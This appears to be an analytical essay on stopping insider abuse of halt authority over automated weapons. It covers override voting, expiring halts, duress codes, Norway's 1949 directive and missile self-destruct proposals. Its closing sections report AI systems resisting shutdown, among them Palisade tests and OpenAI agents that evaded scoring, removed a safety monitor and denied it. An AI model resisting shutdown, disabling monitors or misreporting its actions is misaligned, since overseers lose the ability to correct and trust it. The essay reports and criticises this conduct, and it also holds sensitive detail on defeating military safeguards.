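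Needing several votes also complicates the enemy's bargaining with insiders. If the plot requires exactly two insiders, either can demand more money at the last minute by threatening to withdraw. The enemy can weaken that threat by recruiting a third insider as a spare, but then one more person might reveal the plot.

A more cunning buyer could offer each officer a huge reward, payable only if that officer's vote is decisive. If four officers accept when two votes are enough, no single vote is decisive and the buyer owes almost nothing. Each officer may also feel less guilty, since the halt would have happened without them. The scheme works only if the officers believe the promise and expect others to accept, and a foreign agent working in secret would have trouble convincing them of either.

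A secret ballot makes vote-buying harder because the buyer can't check how anyone voted. Halt orders need signatures, which give investigators a record but would also let a buyer with access to the log check whether the people it bribed had signed. Restricting access to the log during a crisis would help a little, though the enemy could still see whether the drones had returned to base.

Requiring several people also makes coercion harder, because kidnappers have to hold several families at once. The Northern Bank thieves managed to hold two, so a two-person rule is far from immune to threats. Requiring the two votes to come from different cities would make coercion harder still.

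### Committee control of AI shutdown

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) consider similar rules for powerful civilian AI systems that several institutions oversee together. They suggest that shutting down some systems might require every overseer's consent, while other systems might be shut down by any one overseer. These are the two extremes of the *k*-of-*n* rule. With five holders, requiring everyone's consent leads to too many missed halts, and letting any one holder act leads to too many false ones.

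Critch and Krueger's simplest example of shared control is a computer that runs only after several users have entered their passwords, so any one of them can stop it by withholding a password. They recognise that partners who distrust each other might stop a shared system so often that it became useless. They also warn that a malicious person could abuse the power to shut down a system society depends on. For that reason, they say only secure and trustworthy institutions should have that power, and others should be able to revoke it if they suspect abuse.

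Revoking a suspected holder's key would prevent them from sending another halt order, but it would not restart machines that had already stopped. Someone preparing a coup could also revoke the keys of every holder likely to resist before sending in the machines, so revoking a key may need several votes too.

Critch and Krueger also see the danger of a surprise shutdown as a general reason not to build AI systems whose sudden loss would cause widespread harm. A state that followed this advice would keep enough crewed weapons to survive the loss of its automated ones.

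### Halting alone and overriding together

Another design lets any one holder halt the force at once and relies on the others to correct a mistake. If there are *n* holders, *m* of the other *n* − 1 can override the halt.

This gives an honest holder the fastest possible stop, but any *m* plotters among the others can void it. For an insider's false halt to stand, at most *m* − 1 colleagues can remain loyal and able to vote, so the insider needs the other *n* − *m* as accomplices. Because *m* and *n* − *m* add up to *n*, each extra vote required for an override means that voiding an honest halt takes one more plotter and sustaining a false one takes one fewer accomplice.

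The next table shows the trade-off with five holders, which leaves four people to vote on an override. It assumes each votes independently and has a 20% chance of voting against a proper halt. That figure is deliberately high because officers who have not seen the fault themselves may care more about the enemy fleet.

| Votes needed to override | Plotters who can void an honest halt | Accomplices needed to sustain a false halt | False halt overridden if each is 90% likely to vote for it | False halt overridden if each is 50% likely to vote for it | Proper halt wrongly overridden |
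|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 99.6% | 69% | 18% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 94.8% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 66% | 6% | 0.2% |

An officer who can't be reached is as useful to the insider as a traitor. If an override needs all four votes, the enemy can sustain the halt by jamming one person's radio. A state that mainly fears invasion would therefore require two votes, and one that mainly fears a coup or a dangerous malfunction would require three or four. How the government appoints the holders also matters. If a president planning a coup has chosen two of the four, a two-vote override lets those allies cancel any halt meant to stop it.

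The state can strengthen both protections by adding people who may vote on an override but may not order a halt. With eight such people and a four-vote rule, voiding an honest halt takes four plotters, and sustaining a false one takes five accomplices. If each person is 50% likely to vote against a false halt, the group overrides it about 64% of the time, slightly less often than under a two-of-four rule. But the group wrongly overrides 5.6% of proper halts, compared with 18% under the two-of-four rule. The state has to vet, protect and keep in touch with more people, which is easier for a large country than for a small one.

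An override can shorten a freeze but cannot prevent it. In the invented missile raid, each minute of the freeze lets four more weapons through, so if two officers need 12 minutes to agree to an override, 48 more get through. Requiring two votes to halt avoids that loss when the halt is unwarranted, but when it is needed, a faulty battery may keep firing at airliners while the first officer looks for a second. Requiring two votes is therefore better when a freeze does more damage per minute than a malfunction, as it probably would during an invasion. In peacetime, it is probably better to let one person halt the system, subject to a later override.

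Holders who still disagree may keep reversing each other, for example if one who loses an override vote halts the force again. Bostrom and colleagues warn that reversible actions can lead to a wasteful tug-of-war. One solution is to require two votes for any second halt within, say, an hour. An insider would then need an accomplice, and an honest holder would have to convince one colleague.

### Voting in the Minuteman missile system

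The United States already uses both voting and overriding in its Minuteman nuclear missiles. Crews of two officers control the missiles from separate underground launch centres. Only the president can authorise a launch, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, which describes the procedure at a centre that is now a historic site. The crew there verified the president's order, then turned two keys at the same time. The key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

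The two keys together send only one launch vote, and a launch needs a second vote from another centre or an airborne command post. Wiese explains that each officer also has to operate other switches while turning the key. The U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* notes that a crew can send its vote to any number of the missiles in its squadron.

This resembles Moore and Shannon's circuits, with pairs of officers in place of relays in series and a vote among the pairs. Suppose five two-officer crews share a group of missiles and any two crews can launch them. If each officer is 1% likely to turn the key wrongly, independently of the others, the chance of an unauthorised launch is about 1 in 10 million. If each is 90% likely to turn it when ordered, an ordered launch fails about 0.6% of the time. These odds are invented to illustrate how one arrangement can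 make both errors rare.

Several centres can also override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch, though Wiese does not specify how many centres this takes or how long it takes. If an enemy compromised every underground crew, an aircraft could still launch the missiles by radio, provided they were set to accept its signal. An automated force could copy this by having a second channel for release messages, outside the network an insider controls. Plotters could use that channel to cancel a halt made in good faith, so it would need its own voting rule.

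Minuteman is good evidence that engineers can build voting and overriding into one weapon system and that trained crews can operate it. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after a betrayal, because no president has ever ordered these missiles to launch. The crews also have a simpler job than holders of halt authority. They check whether an order is genuine, and the president alone decides whether it is wise, so their votes don't protect against a bad order from the president. Holders have to judge whether a fault is dangerous enough to stop the force. They may also be scattered or asleep, whereas missile crews on alert are at their consoles.

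A launch system can also tolerate delay better than a force that is already fighting. On 23 October 2010, a fault cut off communication between a control centre in Wyoming and 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, 2010). An Air Force spokesman said the public was never in danger. If an air defence network had stopped for that long in the middle of the invented raid, about 180 more drones and missiles would have got through.

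## Limits built into the halt order

An override or a second vote guards against a disloyal holder by involving more people. A state can also limit the halt order itself, so that one person can still stop the force at once but cannot keep all of it stopped for long. These limits work even when nobody suspects the holder, and an honest officer doesn't have to find a colleague before acting. But an insider who knows the limits can plan around them, and a real fault may last longer than the permitted halt.

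Armed forces have published very little about such limits, so the case for most of them rests on invented examples. The main exceptions are a Norwegian directive from 1949 and an old argument over whether nuclear missiles should carry a self-destruct command.

### Confirming a halt after it takes effect

One rule would let any holder of halt authority halt the force immediately but cancel the halt unless a second holder confirms it within a set time. An officer who sees a battery firing at airliners could still stop it immediately. A malicious insider could also halt the force, but would need an accomplice or a colleague they can deceive to keep it halted past the deadline.

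Fooling a colleague may not be hard. The officer at the strait could call a tired deputy, claim that the drones have mistaken fishing boats for landing craft, and ask for a quick confirmation. The deputy would only be confirming a halt that had already happened, and might assume that the officer knew more. It would help if the system attached the drones' targeting records to the request, so that the deputy did not have to rely on the officer's account.

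The designer also has to decide what happens if no answer comes. In 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower approved the Positive Control system for American nuclear bombers. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the bombers would circle at "failsafe" points in the Arctic until they received an order to bomb or to return. Silence therefore meant no attack, which suited nuclear bombers because bombing without an order would have been far worse than waiting too long. Under the confirmation rule, by contrast, a halted force that hears nothing goes back to fighting.

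Whether it is safer for an unconfirmed halt to lapse or continue depends on who is jamming the radios. A foreign enemy could use jamming to prolong a false halt if halts continue without confirmation, but if they lapse, coup plotters could block confirmation of a legitimate halt and wait for the machines to restart. A state could use different defaults for different weapons. Halts on coastal missile batteries might lapse without confirmation, while halts on armed ground robots in the capital would last until someone lifted them. An insider could still disable the robots, but those robots would do little to stop a fleet anyway.

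### Halts that expire

How soon the halt expires matters most in a fast attack. In the invented raid, 300 drones and missiles arrive over an hour, and a 50-minute freeze lets 260 of them through. If the halt expires after 15 minutes and the weapons then take 5 minutes to restart, the freeze lasts 20 minutes and 140 get through. A 15-minute limit works even better against a slow attack, since a fleet sailing at 15 knots covers only 5 nautical miles in 20 minutes.

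Expiry saves time because nobody has to notice the halt, find out whether it was justified or send a release message. Jamming can't block a timer that runs inside each machine. The timer should start when the order arrives, because an enemy can falsify satellite time. It should also sit in hardware that the machine's own software can't alter. Oktenli's proposal for the Modern War Institute would protect permission to fire in a similar way. A mechanism outside the AI system, preferably with a hardware element, would enforce that permission so that an enemy who had misled the AI could not bypass the check.

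The five-minute restart depends on what the machines do while halted. Crews in the original version of the raid needed 20 minutes to restart, and with that delay a 15-minute limit on the halt still lets 200 weapons through. Drones that have flown home also need time to fly back, regardless of the time limit.

An insider who can renew the halt defeats the time limit, because a fresh order every 14 minutes could keep the force frozen until colleagues worked out what was happening. Someone else must therefore agree before the same holder can renew a halt or order a new one citing a different fault. The insider can still order one freeze alone, and an attacker who knows the limit will try to fit as much of the raid as possible into those 20 minutes. But the insider and the attacker need much better timing than they would without a limit, because a halt that starts half an hour too early ends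 before the first missile arrives.

The main risk for an honest holder is that the halt lapses before anyone confirms it and a faulty battery starts firing again. Suppose it takes 10 minutes on average to reach and convince a second holder, and the time varies so that the chance of still waiting after *L* minutes is *e*^(−*L*/10). Shorter limits then reduce the damage from a false halt but make it more likely that a needed one lapses:

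| Time limit (minutes) | Weapons that get through after a false halt | Chance that a needed halt lapses unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 61% |
| 10 | 120 | 37% |
| 15 | 140 | 22% |
| 30 | 200 | 5% |

Contacting three holders at once would cut the 22% to about 1%, if they respond independently. But an insider could then extend the freeze by fooling any one of the three.

Expiry may also make honest officers more willing to act. An officer who fears a treason charge will probably order a halt more readily if it ends by itself than if it could leave the country defenceless all night. Some of the extra halts would be needless, and each would give an enemy a short opening, but an enemy without an insider would not know when to expect one.

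### A smaller halt for a lone holder

A state could also limit a lone holder to halting only part of the force. If the officer at the strait can stop only a fifth of the batteries, and the raid's weapons arrive evenly along the coast, a 50-minute freeze lets through 40 more weapons than a working defence would, compared with 200 more under a full halt.

An enemy with an insider, however, would send its weapons through the gap rather than spread them evenly. If all 300 passed over the frozen fifth, 260 would get through as before. Giving each holder scattered batteries, whose neighbours cover the same sky, would make the gap harder to exploit than giving each holder one stretch of coast.

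Everything that depends on a halted unit, such as the boats that rely on a shared targeting server, also has to count toward the limit. Earlier orders must count too, or the officer could halt a fifth of the force five times in a row.

Limiting how many weapons one officer can halt hinders an honest officer when all the weapons share a fault. If a software update has made every battery misidentify airliners, an officer who can halt only a fifth of the batteries leaves the rest firing. How much this matters depends on how soon the next mistake comes. The two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003 were ten days apart, so one officer could have halted the first battery, and commanders would have had days to agree on a wider halt. They would not have that time if a fault appeared in every battery within the same minute.

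### What keeps running during a halt

An insider would want the safe state that is slowest to reverse, so a rule could let a lone holder of halt authority order the machines to hold fire, but not order them to shut down, land or return home. Their radars would keep tracking and crews would keep the launchers warm, which makes a five-minute restart plausible. The AI rules that Perez surveyed give designers little help with this because none fully explains what a stop must preserve.

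The hold could also leave self-defence active, so a battery stops choosing targets at sea but still shoots at missiles heading for it. Suppose a quarter of the weapons in the raid are heading for the batteries and radars, and the batteries still stop 80% of those. A 20-minute hold then lets 120 weapons through instead of 140. The larger benefit is that the batteries are more likely to survive until the halt ends.

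An insider could still get a complete stop by claiming that the self-defence function had gone wrong. An honest officer may need to make the same claim, because it is sometimes true. In 2003, Patriot batteries mistook aircraft for incoming missiles, so a hold that left self-defence active would not have stopped them from firing.

Oktenli suggests matching human control to the stakes of each action instead of using a single global switch. He was writing about permission to act, but the idea could also limit what one officer may halt alone. One officer might be allowed to stop the whole force from attacking ships or people, because a wrong shot could kill civilians and a short pause usually does little harm. During a missile attack, a pause can also kill civilians, so one officer might be allowed to halt self-defence at only a single battery.

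### A covert signal for duress

Adding a silent alarm to a duress code is easier than deciding what the weapons should do after the code is used. If they ignore the halt order, kidnappers who can see the coast, or talk to someone in the enemy fleet, will notice that the drones are still flying and may kill the hostages. A holder who expects this won't use the code. If the weapons carry out the halt in full, the hostages may be safer, but the state is no better protected until someone responds to the alarm.

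A compromise is a halt that looks complete but lasts only five minutes, after which the drones heading home turn back. In the raid, a five-minute halt and a five-minute restart would let 100 weapons through, 40 fewer than under the ordinary 15-minute limit. The police would have only those few minutes to find the family before the kidnappers saw the drones return, so some holders would still enter the ordinary PIN.

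A bribed officer would normally enter the ordinary PIN too. But if the duress code produced a full halt, a traitor might enter that instead and later tell investigators that a stranger had threatened the officer's children. The duress code therefore produces a shortened halt, so a traitor who uses it for this excuse deprives the enemy of much of the freeze it paid for.

An honest officer might enter the duress code by mistake, and a needed halt would then end after five minutes. The duty desk could ring to check, and the officer could give one agreed answer if all was well and another if kidnappers were listening. This check would work only if a frightened officer remembered a phrase they may have practised once a year.

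### A check through a separate channel

The person who orders a halt usually also supplies the explanation for it. A check through a separate channel lets others test that explanation. Once the halt has taken effect, duty staff who do not report to that person could call the battery crew, look at another service's radar and ask whether anyone else has seen the reported fault.

Sending the halt order over two networks would not protect against an insider with halt authority, because the officer's signature is valid on both. In Norway in 1940, a call to the government by another route might have exposed the forged surrender orders sooner, but would not have cast doubt on General Laurantzon's order at Trondheim, which was genuine.

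An insider can prepare for the check by inventing a fault that nobody can see. If the officer says that an enemy has tampered with the software, a crew looking at a radar screen can't tell whether this is true. Staff could let the halt expire unless an engineer finds some sign of tampering, but then the force would also restart if an enemy really had altered its software without leaving an obvious trace.

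The check does little to hinder an honest holder of halt authority if it comes after the halt. If the check had to come first, an enemy could prevent every halt by cutting the second line.

### Norway's 1949 directive

After the invasion of 1940, Norway adopted a stronger limit than any of these. A royal resolution of 10 June 1949 established the *Direktiver for militære befalingsmenn og militære sjefer ved væpnet angrep på Norge* (directives for military officers and commanders in the event of an armed attack on Norway). By custom, a copy hung in every military office until after the Cold War, so Norwegians call the document *plakaten på veggen*, "the poster on the wall".

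The directive applied to everyone from sergeant upwards. An armed attack meant that foreign forces had entered Norwegian land, sea or airspace without permission and either clearly had hostile intentions or used force against Norwegian troops. An attack in an officer's area triggered full mobilisation there. If the king and government could not act, an attack anywhere triggered it nationwide. Nobody could recall a mobilisation until every soldier had reported for duty, and officers had to treat any order cancelling it as false, even one in the name of the king or a ministry.

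Officers had to commit all available forces as soon as possible. They had to fight on even if the situation seemed hopeless, others had given up or the enemy threatened civilian targets. If the enemy had captured the king or the government, or if either was otherwise unable to act, officers had to ignore any order from them to stop resisting.

Troops who had to retreat were to continue fighting elsewhere in Norway or abroad. If Norway had to surrender, every officer who could was required to join Norwegian forces overseas. The duty to resist included espionage and sabotage after an invasion, and prisoners were forbidden to give the enemy information or their word of honour. Commanders also had to assume that a fifth column would be active before and during an attack, and to work with the police to protect their troops and the mobilisation from it.

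Several of these rules correspond to failures in 1940. Under the directive, the surrender order that reached Rauer, the threat against Horten, and Quisling's broadcast would all have been invalid reasons to stop.

The directive offers less protection against an insider who is still free and in office. General Dzúr was under threat but still free when he told the Czechoslovak army to stay in its barracks in 1968. A Norwegian defence minister under the same kind of threat could not have cancelled a mobilisation, but officers ordered to hold fire might have been unsure whether the minister still counted as able to act. No directive could have made General Laurantzon fight, but this one would have given his subordinates clear grounds to disobey him.

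In June 1968 about 11,000 Soviet soldiers and 210 tanks gathered near Norway's northern border. According to a story that may be apocryphal, the local Norwegian commander telephoned the defence minister to ask what he should do if they crossed, and the minister asked whether he had read the poster on the wall. The Soviet forces stood down on 10 June. True or not, the story illustrates the advantage of a standing rule. The commander already had his orders on the poster, so an enemy would have gained little by cutting the telephone line or corrupting the person who answered it.

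Switzerland and Sweden had similar rules. On 18 April 1940, nine days after the invasion of Norway, the Swiss government and General Henri Guisan, the army's commander-in-chief, told soldiers to treat any broadcast or leaflet that cast doubt on the country's will to resist as enemy propaganda. In 1943, the Swedish government first issued *Om kriget kommer* ("If War Comes"), a booklet that told the public that any message calling off resistance was false. The government repeated the point in new versions in 2018 and 2024. Both rules concern public announcements more than orders from a soldier's own superior, so they would have worked better against Quisling than against Laurantzon.

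A state could follow the Norwegian example and program its weapons to reject every halt order once an invasion had begun. The officer at the strait would have no halt authority to misuse. But nobody could stop a battery that was firing on a ferry, or make the weapons stop fighting after a ceasefire. Human soldiers under the directive could still recognise a ferry and hold their fire, so giving them an unconditional duty to resist was much less dangerous than giving one to machines would be.

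A narrower rule could keep some of the protection. A ban on long halts of the whole force could apply only during the first hours of an invasion, just as the directive's ban on recalling a mobilisation ended once everyone had reported. Single batteries would remain easy to stop. The force could also reject halts from captured holders, provided someone cancelled their keys in time.

The narrower rule makes the power to declare that an invasion has begun a new target. A leader planning a coup could announce a false attack to stop officials from halting the machines. More than one institution should therefore have to agree to the declaration, and it should shorten the halt that one official can order alone, not remove the power to order it.

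### Destroying a missile after launch

American designers faced a similar choice over whether anyone should be able to stop a nuclear missile in flight. Test missiles usually carried explosives that a safety officer could set off remotely if the missile went off course. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser as saying that Strategic Air Command, the organisation in charge of the missiles, refused to put this mechanism on operational ones because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to blow them all up in flight. General Thomas Power, who led the command, warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let knowledgeable agents "dud" the weapon.

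In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel argued that both superpowers should consider such a mechanism anyway. In a 1971 agreement, each had promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched by accident or without authorisation. As far as he knew, neither could do this to a missile in flight, and he found no official American study of the idea.

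Frankel's system would detect each launch with radar, satellites or sensors at the silo. A control centre would decide whether the launch was authorised and, if not, send a destruct code to the missile by satellite. The centre would have to decide during the missile's flight, which Frankel put at about 20 minutes for an intercontinental missile. He calculated that the satellite's transmitter would need no more than 12 watts, so power would not be an obstacle.

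The code would be a random number of 32 binary digits, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing correctly would be about 1 in 43 million. Theft was a more serious risk. Frankel noted that a spy at one missile field could obtain codes for only a small part of the arsenal, but more codes would be held together higher up the chain of command. He proposed storing the codes in groups at separate sites, or splitting each code among several sites. The same reasoning supports limiting how much of an automated force one holder can stop.

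No arrangement could remove the risk of espionage, and Frankel quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel therefore proposed a second code, the *disable code*, which would permanently switch off a missile's destruct mechanism. Leaders would send it only after an irreversible decision to launch. After that, an enemy could not use the destruct codes even if it had all of them.

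Frankel went too far in concluding that security was no longer a logical reason to reject the idea. The disable code meets Power's objection only if someone sends it, and an insider responsible for sending it could withhold it. Someone planning an unauthorised launch would also want to steal the code. Frankel suggested keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command, even if launch codes had passed to lower levels, which makes theft harder but again concentrates trust in a few people.

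The disable code is also a poor model for an automated force. Stopping one stray missile may matter little once leaders have decided to fight a nuclear war, but in a conventional war, people most need to be able to stop a malfunctioning weapon during the fighting. If commanders had permanently disabled the Patriots' halt mechanism at the start of the Iraq war, nobody could have used it after a Patriot shot down the first friendly aircraft.

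The US Air Force requires software safeguards that make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, according to the Arms Control Association. Making it easy to stop a missile before launch is reasonable because the missile can still be launched later, unlike one that has been destroyed. A destruct command is in effect a permanent halt, so Power's objection is weaker for weapons that hold fire for 15 minutes and then resume.

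Frankel also recognised that the other side may need proof that a weapon has been stopped. Disarming a warhead in flight would be the cheapest method, but the threatened country could not tell that the warhead was harmless and might retaliate. He preferred to destroy it where the other side's instruments could confirm the explosion. A halt meant to calm a rival in a crisis may also need to be visible, for instance by having the drones turn back. Unfortunately, an attacker would see this too and know that the insider had kept the bargain.

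Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they were uneasy about destruct mechanisms because they would make the missiles more complicated and less reliable. They disliked launch locks even more, since a lock could stop a captain from firing, while a destruct command came after the captain's job was done. Another possible objection was that a president who could cancel a launch might use missiles to play "chicken" with an opponent, though Frankel thought this unrealistic.

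### A workable combination

| Safeguard | Effect on an insider | How the insider could still succeed | Cost to an honest holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation after the halt | Needs a second person to prolong it | Fool or recruit a colleague | A needed halt may lapse |
| Automatic expiry | Gets one short freeze | Time it precisely, or renew it if the rules allow | A fault may outlast the limit |
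| Smaller scope | Can stop only part of the force | Tell the enemy where the gap is | A shared fault continues elsewhere |
| Hold with sensors and self-defence on | Cannot keep weapons down for a long restart | Claim that self-defence is faulty | Self-defence may really be faulty |
| Duress signal | None if bribed; a coerced holder can warn others | Enter the ordinary PIN | A mistyped PIN may shorten a needed halt |
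| Separate-channel check | Has to support the false explanation | Invent a fault that nobody can see | Little, if the check follows the halt |
| Ban on halts during an invasion | Has no halt to misuse | Act before the ban begins | Cannot stop a malfunction |

Several of these limits can be combined while still letting one officer act immediately. In one possible design, any holder of halt authority can make the whole force hold fire at once, with its sensors and self-defence still on. The hold lapses after 15 minutes unless a second holder confirms it using evidence received through a separate channel. A lone holder can also shut down one battery completely, and it stays off until engineers have examined it. Shutting down a second battery or powering down more of the force requires two holders. Halts on armed robots in the state's own cities do not lapse, so coup plotters cannot wait for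 them to end.

If an insider ordered the force-wide hold just as the hypothetical raid began, about 120 weapons would get through instead of 260, assuming a quarter of the weapons were heading for the defences. More might get through the gap left by the one silenced battery. An accomplice could confirm the halt and prolong the freeze until others overrode it. If the override took 30 minutes and restarting took another five, about 165 weapons would get through.

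An honest officer who found one faulty battery could silence it as quickly as before and keep it off without anyone's agreement. The design works less well if the self-defence function has failed in every battery, because the officer can silence only one before a second holder answers. With three colleagues on call, each taking 10 minutes on average to respond, the first would answer after just over three minutes on average, and another battery could shoot down an airliner in that time.

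## Whether the machines should judge a halt order

Expiry, confirmation and limits on scope are rules that people write in advance and machines follow. A more ambitious proposal would let the machines judge each halt order. An AI system at the strait that could see the invasion fleet moving might ask why one officer had ordered every battery to halt. It might even refuse to stop, as some human officers have refused stand-down orders.

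A system that could judge a halt order would restore some of the scrutiny lost when halts bypass the chain of officers, without the telephone calls. A battery's software usually has more information about what is in the sky than a general at a desk, and it can't be bribed or coerced through threats to its family. If it refused a treacherous halt in the invented raid, the defence would keep working and only 60 of the 300 weapons would get through, a better result than any of the limits on the halt order achieves.

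A careful designer would narrowly limit the system's power to refuse a halt order. The system might refuse only if only one holder of halt authority had signed the order, several sensors showed weapons approaching, and the battery's self-tests had found no fault.

### A judge with the same fault as the weapon

Commanders most need to halt a weapon when its assessment of the situation is wrong. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had misclassified them as missiles. A battery with that fault would meet the conditions for refusing even an honest halt order, because it would detect an attack, a single signature on the order and no failed self-test.

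In the starting case of the decision rule for safeguards, a safeguard that stops 90% of insider halts is worth having if it blocks no more than 9% of honest ones. Suppose a system that can refuse halt orders blocks only 5% of honest halts when its sensors and software work properly, which is within that limit. If half of all needed halts arise because the system detects an attack that isn't happening, and it refuses 80% of those, then it blocks 42.5% of honest halts overall and does almost five times as much expected harm as it prevents. These figures are invented, but any system that judges orders by its own sensors will have some version of this problem.

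The system may also have nothing suspicious to detect when the order comes. The officer at the strait sent the drones home while the fleet was still across the water. To undo that halt, the machines would have to resume fighting by themselves once the ships sailed. Letting them do this is more dangerous than letting them refuse a halt order, because a force that can cancel a halt it has already accepted might also cancel a ceasefire when it mistakes a rival's patrol for an attack.

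If a system can refuse halt orders, an enemy could exploit it without recruiting anyone. The enemy might plant forged messages suggesting that an honest holder of halt authority had taken a bribe, or create false radar tracks that made a halt look treacherous. An air-defense battery would then keep firing at an airliner, or waste its interceptors on decoys, while its own commanders tried to stop it. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight could do the same.

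A leader planning a coup could also exploit the function by having engineers train the machines to distrust the lawful holders. Inspectors would struggle to notice this. If machines must obey every valid halt, one refusal in a test is evidence of a defect or tampering. Once some refusals are legitimate, inspectors have to work out the reason for each, which makes it easier to hide a secret loyalty of the kind Davidson and his co-authors describe.

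Commanders would have the same difficulty in battle. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon with orders to defend "at all costs". When the crisis eases, its commanders try to recall it, but it treats the recall as contradicting its goal and carries on. The example doesn't show that any real weapon behaves this way. But a weapon that refused a recall because it had correctly detected treachery would look the same to headquarters, which would have little time to find out whether the refusal was justified.

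The comparison with a loyal officer is also weak because the scale differs. An officer who wrongly refuses a stand-down order keeps one battery or battalion fighting. Machines running the same software would probably all refuse the same order, so one error of judgement could make the whole force impossible to stop.

### What developers' rules require

The companies that build the most capable AI models have mostly decided that a model should not resist an order to stop. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of the new section on human oversight. Under that section, a GPT model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and it must obey an instruction to pause or abandon a task. It may not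 obstruct a correction, conceal relevant information or evade monitoring, even indirectly. Because its judgement may be wrong even when it feels certain, it must never put that judgement above a legitimate decision by the people responsible for governing it. A model that disagrees should object through the proper channels, where these exist. Users and developers cannot override any of these rules.

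How the section would apply to a corrupt official depends on the words "authorised" and "legitimate". The officer at the strait is authorised, but few people would call a bribed officer's order legitimate. If a model must decide whether an order is legitimate before obeying it, the model regains the power to refuse. If any order from the right person counts as legitimate, the model can only raise the alarm. The second reading seems closer to what OpenAI intends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that a model should actively support shutdown and also flag any evidence that someone has compromised the oversight.

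OpenAI does not want models to choose whom to obey. According to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, training them to pick instructions by the company's own view of what is good for society would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Similarly, a supplier that trained a missile battery to recognise treachery would be helping to decide which of a state's officers the battery obeyed. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how a defence ministry would react.

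Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Its earlier *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control among the dangers the company tracks, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A weapon designed to be able to refuse halt orders would partly fit that description.

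Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, emphasizes character more than rules, as Mowshowitz observes. It is also the most direct about compromised authority. Under the version published in January 2026, if Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen it or is training it without permission, it should stop helping and become passive, but it should still not resist being shut down. Claude is therefore meant to stop working when its chain of command is corrupted, which is what the insider at the strait wants.

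That remedy makes sense when stopping does little harm, and OpenAI has made a similar assumption. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models to "default to inaction" if two of its highest rules conflicted. A user usually loses an answer or some time when a chatbot does nothing, but missiles get through if an air defence battery does nothing during a raid. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that its caution could sometimes lead to worse outcomes, and accepts this because nobody can yet verify that a model's judgement deserves more trust. But none of this guidance was designed for situations in which an enemy benefits from the stop.

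The companies did not write these documents as rules for weapons. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the Model Spec covers the GPT models in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's service for outside developers. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it. OpenAI's 2025 text also contained a few commitments for every deployment, including that humanity should control how AI is used, and Mowshowitz found these unchanged a year later. They would presumably extend to a military deployment, but they do not specify which human may halt a missile battery. It is unclear whether any company trains military versions to follow its detailed shutdown rules. Much of the software in weapons only steers or recognises targets and could not apply written principles.

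### Evidence that AI systems interfere with being stopped

Even where the rules do apply, models don't always follow them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested what models do when a shutdown would interrupt a simple task. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* found that several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when explicitly instructed not to. In some versions of the test, a model interfered in up to 97% of runs. The rate varied greatly with the wording and placement of the instructions. These were artificial tests of models that are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about how a weapon would behave. The sensitivity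 to wording is more worrying, because a halt order has to work however an officer phrases it.

Evidence from 2026 comes from OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Perez reports that the agents that broke out of a test in July also tried to evade the automated system scoring them. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the company's September disclosures, including one incident in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". In October, Constantin writes, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

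None of these cases involved a weapon, and tampering with a monitor is not the same as refusing to stop, but they still count against letting machines judge halt orders. Engineers cannot yet make a capable AI system accept every stop. A system that accepted every stop except the treacherous ones would be harder to build, because it would also have to detect treason. Progress on making systems accept stops has been modest. Max Harms, who runs a fund for research on *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction, awarded prizes in September 2026 and wrote in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* that he did not consider any of the past year's publications "huge leaps" in understanding corrigibility.

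### Obeying at once and alerting the other holders

A compromise would use what the machines can detect without giving them a veto. Each machine would check the signature on a halt order and, if it was valid, obey at once without judging whether the order was wise or honest. It would then alert the other holders of halt authority and record the circumstances.

The alert would contain the name of the holder, the stated reason, the units affected and the safe state. It would also include what the sensors showed when the order arrived, such as ships leaving port, and the results of the latest self-tests. Every halt should produce an alert in the same form. If the machine sent one only when an order looked suspicious, it would be judging orders again, and an insider could learn how to avoid triggering an alert.

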